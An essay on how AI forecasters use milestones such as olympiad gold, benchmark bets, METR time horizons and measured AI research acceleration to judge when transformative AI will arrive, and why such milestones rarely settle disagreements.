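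Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of this trouble. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues compare the years by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing everything:

| Survey | Respondents to the task question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
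| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060, although the respondents expected several of the narrower milestones sooner than people had in 2016.

The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year in the six years after the first survey, a period that included AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. It moved by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts did not ask people why their forecasts had changed, and different people answered each time, so the results can't prove that language models caused the shift. But any effect the game wins had in persuading machine-learning researchers that general AI was near is too small to see in these forecasts.

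Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the overall date. Of the 32 tasks, 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The 2023 respondents still thought it would be 22 years before AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of a top journal. That forecast soon looked far too cautious because of progress in research mathematics.

### A question that combined a game with other tests

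One way to stop a narrow champion from counting as general AI is to require several feats from the same system. A well-known question on Metaculus does this for what it calls "weakly general AI". A single system must:

- hold a conversation well enough to pass a specified version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense that depends on working out what pronouns refer to
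- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs that share a menu would not qualify. Early Atari programs did very badly at *Montezuma's Revenge* because the player must complete a long series of actions before earning any points.

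AlphaGo would fail every part of this test. But requiring a system to pass every part has its own drawback, because the last part passed determines the date. If a model can do everything on the list except play the 1984 video game, the question stays open until somebody trains or tests a model on that game, even if everyone agrees that the model could learn it. The forecast date may then depend more on the labs' priorities than on what AI can do.

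### The olympiad bet

The best-documented bet on a milestone concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. The problems require proofs, and nearly all contestants fail to solve the hardest ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the International Mathematical Olympiad in November 2021, while looking for a disagreement that events would settle before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky had suggested several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before that transformation. They couldn't turn those into a bet that would resolve soon. The only clear disagreement they found was about the olympiad.

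In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. They bet for credit as forecasters rather than money.

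They measured this credit in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice as much probability to what actually happens. Treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the possible scores were:

- An AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.
- No AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano.

The stakes were unequal but fair, because each man could expect to gain by his own forecast. Yudkowsky's forecast gave him a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, an average gain of about 0.05 bits. Christiano's forecast gave him an average gain of about 0.04 bits.

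One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards trust the winner twice as much as the loser. Christiano first put this in the post, then moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that it was far too strong. Neither man had studied the question for more than a few hours, and the reader would have shifted by only about 5%. Christiano agreed that an observer could reasonably not update much.

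### What Christiano said a loss would mean

Before the result, Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on smooth improvement as models grow.

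Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3. By Bayes' rule, this implies that he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it wouldn't. Given his overall 8% chance of a gold medal, the two probabilities are about 13% and 6%.

The same numbers imply that if no AI had won, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have dropped from 25% to about 24%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%. These changes are small because he already expected that no AI would win.

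Christiano also cautioned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about an unfamiliar field, since he had never worked on automated theorem proving. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on the problem and it was worth little money, so a sudden success would not contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields. Even so, he had committed in advance to holding his views on takeoff less firmly if he lost.

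### Was gold the right test?

Readers with olympiad experience thought Christiano had underestimated how easily a machine might win gold. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some problems that require insight from a person can be solved with long, mechanical algebra. A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought a specialised geometry program was almost certainly possible already. Such a program would secure 14 points in a year with two geometry problems.

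The former medallist used the 2015 contest as an example. Five of its six problems were of kinds that might suit machines, so a purpose-built system could have scored 35 points out of 42 without solving the sixth. By this argument, a collection of narrow tools, as specialized for olympiads as Deep Blue was for chess, could have won a gold medal.

Christiano largely agreed. He had meant to predict that the hardest problems would be very difficult for machines, and with four contests, an AI might get lucky with an easy year. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing them all, but he committed to a mechanical rule so that nobody could argue about the choice later. He would use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, he would use problem 3 instead.

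The two forecasts also look low compared with others from the time. One commenter gave 30%. Another said that most people in deep learning would probably go higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. This made Christiano uneasy because he had hoped Yudkowsky's view would be the unusual one. On the prediction site Manifold, one trader pushed the probability of gold down from 58% to 40% and considered it a good bet.

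### The result

In July 2024 DeepMind announced a system that had scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. Christiano had said a silver would not change his forecasts or earn Yudkowsky any credit. He had put the chance of a bronze or silver at perhaps 20%.

That system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and the system failed to solve problem 3. It also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows. Someone who remembered the forecast only as "4% on the hardest problem" might have thought Christiano had lost that one too.

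In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Both scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under the rule. So Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, but Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, held up through 2025.

Christiano confirmed the result, according to a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and the Manifold market paid out on bets on gold. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problems would move him in the same direction but somewhat less. By that rule, this result alone should have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to somewhat below 40%.

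Yudkowsky deserves a little credit for being less surprised than Christiano when an AI won gold, but he had still thought it much more likely that no AI would win. The trader who left the market at 40% gave gold two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability, and so outscored him by 1.3 bits, more than the one bit by which Yudkowsky outscored Christiano.

By then it was also less clear how the bet related to the original argument. When the result came in, one commenter admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The two men had started by arguing about how the world would change as AI approached and passed human level, and had ended up betting on school mathematics. The bet was easy to settle partly because it was so far from their actual disagreement.

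### Betting on a bundle

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI forecasting, took a different approach in April 2022. Another writer had argued that leaders in effective altruism should treat very short timelines as an emergency. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was overstated, and published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

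- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems.
- AI scores above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- AI wins an olympiad gold.
- A lab uses an enormous amount of computing power, or a billion dollars' worth of hardware, to train one model.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person.
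- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded in 2023, about two years before the deadline, as language models improved quickly.

The bundle was riskier for them than it may have looked. If they had thought each event was only 20% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of at least two would still have been 42%, which left little room for error in a bet at even odds. Yudkowsky's adverse selection also worked against them, because any two events were enough to lose the bet, and AI would first achieve the tasks whose difficulty they had most overestimated. The Metaculus question has the opposite bias, since its date depends on when the last requirement is met.

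The milestones weren't independent either. The same general-purpose models take exams, solve competition problems and write programs, so progress on one of these benchmarks made progress on the others more likely. Seven milestones can therefore provide far fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence. The robot and car milestones would have tested more distinct abilities, but the bet could be lost even if AI met neither.

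Other forecasters made similar mistakes about the same benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, as well as on a test of reading long passages. Superforecasters have an outstanding record of predicting world events, but that was not enough to prevent the error.

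### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

People with short timelines made more accurate predictions in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Half expected AI to be able to outdo people at every cognitive task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

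The forecasters' median predictions were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research and development. But according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

These forecasters didn't overestimate the next year's scores, as a group that expects AGI by 2030 might have. This is modest evidence for their longer-term views. But someone can extend a benchmark's trend by a year without knowing what will happen once AI systems reach the maximum score. Two forecasters could agree on every score for 2025 and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of real work.

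### What makes a good milestone?

In 2023, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, proposed some criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to judge. It should mark something important, such as a crucial new ability or an effect on the economy. It should measure what people want to know, rather than something that accompanies it in humans but may not in machines. It should also be hard to satisfy the wording without achieving what the milestone was meant to show.

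Newman's example of such a route is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book that a program named Racter wrote in 1984. It would meet the milestone "an AI publishes a book", but it was mostly nonsense, and people were interested in it only because a computer had written it.

Beating the world champion at Go is about as clear as a milestone can be, and it marked an advance in machine learning. But it does poorly on Newman's other tests, since a program as narrow as Deep Blue could reach this milestone. AI Impacts' version of the question closes one loophole by limiting practice games, but this makes the milestone less clear. For instance, it is not obvious how many games of Go a language model has "played" by reading about them.

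Olympiad gold is a slightly less clear milestone, since people disputed the time limits and the hardest problem. It is more important than Go because mathematical reasoning is useful in science and engineering. The bet would also have counted a gold won by the former medallist's collection of narrow tools, even without showing progress toward general intelligence. The winning systems were general-purpose models, so the result was more informative than the bet's terms had guaranteed.

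The contest is still only an indirect test of whether AI can do research, which is what people want to know. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a teenager can find in a few hours, while a researcher may spend years on a statement without knowing whether it is true or can be proved. Newman preferred new theorems that mathematicians would value regardless of who had proved them, and suggested a university mathematics contest only as an easier substitute. He also wanted to exclude results from special-purpose systems. He considered a single publishable theorem only modest evidence of creativity, and thought a growing number across many fields would be much stronger evidence.

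## Which milestones move safety researchers' forecasts now?

Newman had considered one publishable theorem modest evidence of creativity, and in 2026 AI proved far more than one. But when several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines that November, the first reason most of them gave was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Why forecasters watch AI research

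Many safety researchers fear that AI will speed up its own development. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, and people might have little time to notice and correct mistakes. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reports that in some economic models this process could compress many years of progress into months.

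For researchers who fear this acceleration, research tasks are a more informative test than games. A company that is about to automate its research must already have AI that does most research tasks well, but the same AI could be hopeless at StarCraft. AI is therefore much more likely to succeed at research tasks if the acceleration is near than if it is far away, and failure is a good reason to expect the acceleration later.

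Some forecasters now define their milestones by AI research itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They define it as an AI that the leading AI company would not give up for coding, even if keeping it meant firing its human software engineers. The group's next milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A program that won at every board game would not bring a company closer to either milestone.

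These definitions are harder to check than the result of a Go match, because no company has to choose between its staff and its AI. Forecasters have to use other measurements to estimate how close a company is to meeting them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of these measurements is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. It then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve can take this form:

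chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- b determines how quickly the model's success rate drops as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1. It completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take a person, so the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. Someone who needs 80% reliability can rely on this model only for tasks of up to an hour.

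Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for long-range forecasts because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2035. Hours of human work give a single scale for old and new models. The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last two are later results:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
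|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Leading public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months implied growth of a little over threefold a year. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

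Several forecasters have stated what horizon they expected before a result came out, then changed their minds after seeing it. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. When GPT-5 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at 2.3 hours. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past, but without very large jumps.

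When Opus 4.5 was the leading model, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast she abandoned, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then.

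The AI Futures Project also relied on horizons at first. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of METR's data.

### What a time horizon leaves out

The horizons are less precise than they look on a graph. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

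The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, an average expert would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and AI has been improving faster than the trend suggests.

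Even with a reliable doubling time, forecasters can't tell when AI could replace a researcher. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month in about nine months and a working year in a little under two years. But Lifland and colleagues pointed out in August that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a graph can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may take a small improvement in ability, while doubling it from one day to two may require a skill that models lack.

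The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on tests also exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of AI ability into horizons instead of measuring both kinds of work directly.

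Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if it stayed the same size, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on tests. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the tests will become steadily less useful for predicting when AI can take over a researcher's work.

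METR's November report also included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are closer to a senior researcher's work than most programming tasks, since much of that job is deciding what is worth testing.

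### The mathematics of 2026

Meanwhile, AI was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics:

- In September, an internal OpenAI language model showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.
- In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard methods give is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.
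- In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

The Riemann proof also shows how people can check results that are far too long to read. Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

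These results are much stronger evidence than Deep Blue's win that current methods are general. Deep Blue succeeded only at chess, whereas Claude also writes software, and Claude Fable 5.2 plays the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 well. And the Riemann hypothesis had no published proof for a model to memorise, unlike the Sylow theorems, which a LessWrong poster had once named as a test.

These results are weaker evidence that AI can now do everything a mathematician does. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, and outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trained its internal model. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees hardly any sign that it can pose important questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics. In *Math 2.0* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao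 criticises the "excessive emphasis" on using AI to solve open problems and would rather it supported mathematical understanding.

Other researchers thought the time for such distinctions had passed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said to panic about AI when it solved the Clay Millennium Problems. These seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson now hears people say that of course AI can do this, and that they will reconsider when it does something else. He sees AlphaGo as the first sign of what was coming, a decade before the results of 2026.

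His complaint is fair to anyone who did name these problems as the test, but the test may not have been a good one. People chose the Millennium Problems because they are extremely hard for mathematicians, and a task's difficulty for humans can be a very misleading measure of progress toward general intelligence, as happened with chess.

### Why easily checked tasks fall first

A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests without human help, so a model can make millions of attempts during reinforcement learning and learn from each one. Most work can't be checked this way. For example, it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile.

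Yudkowsky's adverse selection may apply here too. The tasks that AI masters first may be the easiest to check, which would make them a poor sample of hard intellectual work. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks fit this explanation.

Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, gives the best reply to this argument. AI solved a Millennium Problem without the ability to ask powerful questions, so lacking it may not hold AI back much elsewhere. He also argues that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, but an AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

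Patel's example is the transformer, a design published in 2017 that today's language models are based on. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented it two years earlier because most of the ingredients were already known. An AI that combines known ideas from neighbouring fields, as current models do in mathematics, might find many such improvements.

One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof at little cost, while a company can confirm that a training method works in its largest models only by training one, which may take months and a great deal of money. Trials on small models cost less, but a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. AI research falls between mathematics, where models can get almost unlimited feedback, and the month-long laboratory experiments that limited Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo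 Zero.

### The study that changed forecasts

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied the performance of released and unreleased models, growth in computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

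The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers.

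The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's study. Before the study, even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than his co-authors did, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They call METR's study the biggest single reason for the change.

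Their calculation starts with how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Measured in multiples, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the figure they use. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched this effect, and in half of those the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

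These dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace. If that pace is 1.4 times the old one instead of double, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.3. The measurement is so surprising that it may be wrong, as well as the model. The group looked for mistakes in its model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Its forecast also draws on other evidence that points the same way, such as how much of Anthropic's research AI already does.

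Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considered what the study meant for this policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, though she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. She wrote that if each speed-up led to the next, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

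Mathematics was not the main reason for either of these changes, but it mattered much more to Patel. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. In three years, models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Problem in 88 hours. Patel sees the speed of progress in mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research, and he cites METR's study as evidence that the acceleration has begun.

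His two kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. METR measured the speed-up mostly on tasks with clear answers, and proofs are the clearest example of such tasks. If progress on these tasks turns out to be a poor guide to progress in the rest of research, both arguments become weaker.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his earlier doubts about AI. He says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all office work. But he expects AI research to be automated before most other jobs, and the improved AI to overcome these limits.

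### The case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, the AI researcher whose forecasts Ord had compared with Kokotajlo's, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and become more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed the difference was not huge and that either chance was high enough to justify a serious plan.

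Erdil's middle estimate for full automation was 2040. In March, Ord had reported Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of remote work as 2045, so Erdil may also have moved his forecast earlier, though the two definitions may differ. Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen the same proofs and study, but they still disagree by more than a decade about the most likely date.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date AGI arrives matters less than people assume. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI will not have sudden effects when it reaches any particular level of ability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable when first tested and had consequences within weeks. A new AI model changes the economy only as businesses redesign their work around it, which can take decades. They think that if a company announced tomorrow that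 it had built AGI, other people would have no clear reason to act differently.

This argument is strong for hospitals, law firms and factories, but weaker for AI research, where a company can start using a model the day it builds it. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is extremely fast compared with the adoption of earlier technologies. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, safety researchers may have to respond long before the rest of the economy has changed much.

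Kapoor welcomed METR's harder and more creative tests in November. He was not surprised that models did badly on the open-ended ones, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand what the models can do.

### What each side expects next

Their expectations for the next few years differ enough to check:

| Forecaster | Main grounds | Expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Measured speed-up of AI research | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
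| Patel | Mathematics and the measured speed-up | AI that matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Naam | Records of real work at OpenAI and Google | Horizons on real work that stay far below those on tests |
| Erdil | His own longer forecast for full automation | By 2027, AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed |
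| Narayanan and Kapoor | How slowly earlier technologies spread | Gradual effects over decades, with no sudden change when AI reaches some level |

A system that could beat any game on Steam would be far more general than AlphaStar, but its arrival should barely change anyone's view of whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right, because both consider it likely. Erdil expects one within about a year, and Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, must expect at least as much progress.

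METR's judgment tasks could better distinguish between these two views. If models start designing tests that METR's researchers want to use, they will have learned to choose good research questions after learning to answer them, as Patel's forecast requires. If the models' time horizons grow another tenfold while METR's staff still reject every test the models design, the case that AI has mainly mastered what is easy to check will be much stronger.

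## Why do milestones rarely settle the argument?

More results on METR's judgment tasks may not end the dispute, because people can disagree about what any result means. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that such disagreement would continue until AGI arrived. In the essay containing his adverse-selection argument, he wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no sign so clear that everyone would accept it and act. He based the comparison on an experiment in social psychology.

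### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described an experiment in which they piped what looked like smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups, but only three of eight groups reported it, even though the smoke became thick enough to make people cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

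Students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly (Grace, 2021, *Beyond fire alarms*).

Yudkowsky attributed the result to pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety, even though they are also only trying to look calm. On his account, a fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but people can leave when it rings without looking foolish.

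He suspected that many people who called AGI too uncertain to act on were also afraid of looking foolish. As a test, he suggested imagining that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty isn't what causes the hesitation.

### Why he expected every sign to be arguable

People can always say, as they did with Deep Blue, that a success shows the task was easier than they had thought. Nobody knows how many more insights AGI requires, so people are about as uncertain after a breakthrough as before it. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard because companies pay them to do what is difficult with current tools, so those who judge the distance to AGI by the difficulty of their own job will get much the same answer every year.

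Even the people who build a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, accepted that a secret lab could be far ahead but replied that seeing no sign of one is still slight evidence against it.

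Another reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still needed is 20. Someone who estimates 20 each time is right but gets no warning before the 1 comes up. The comparison works if AGI depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, but less well if ability builds up measurably, as METR's time horizons suggest.

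Yudkowsky also imagined a flood of papers showing AI meeting fundamental challenges at an increasing pace, until even cautious people suggested that AGI might be only 15 years away. He offered this as one implausibly specific story, but AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 resembles it. Some forecasters, such as Lifland and colleagues, reacted more strongly than the people in his story. Erdil saw the same results and kept a much longer timeline, so people could still disagree about what the results meant.

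Yudkowsky accepted only a running AGI as an alarm, and even that may not settle the argument. He treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as an AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader commented on his essay to ask whether it counted as one. People still disagree about whether much stronger models do.

### A question for the experts

Before writing the essay, Yudkowsky attended a conference where most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years.

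After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large", the reader must work out whether "it" is the trophy or the bag. At the time, AI scored between 50% and 60% on these puzzles, and one panellist was quite confident that it would not reach 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later, a new method raised the score to 70%.

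Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress. He argued that someone who knows what AI won't be able to do in ten years should find it easy to name something it won't be able to do in two.

The panellists' two answers seem to have been good ones, so they knew more about the near future than their hesitation suggested. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, scored 71% on Winograd schemas, against 63% for the best earlier language models and about 92% for people, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni*. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu still listed a dishwashing robot as a future milestone, though they also required it to be about as fast as a person.

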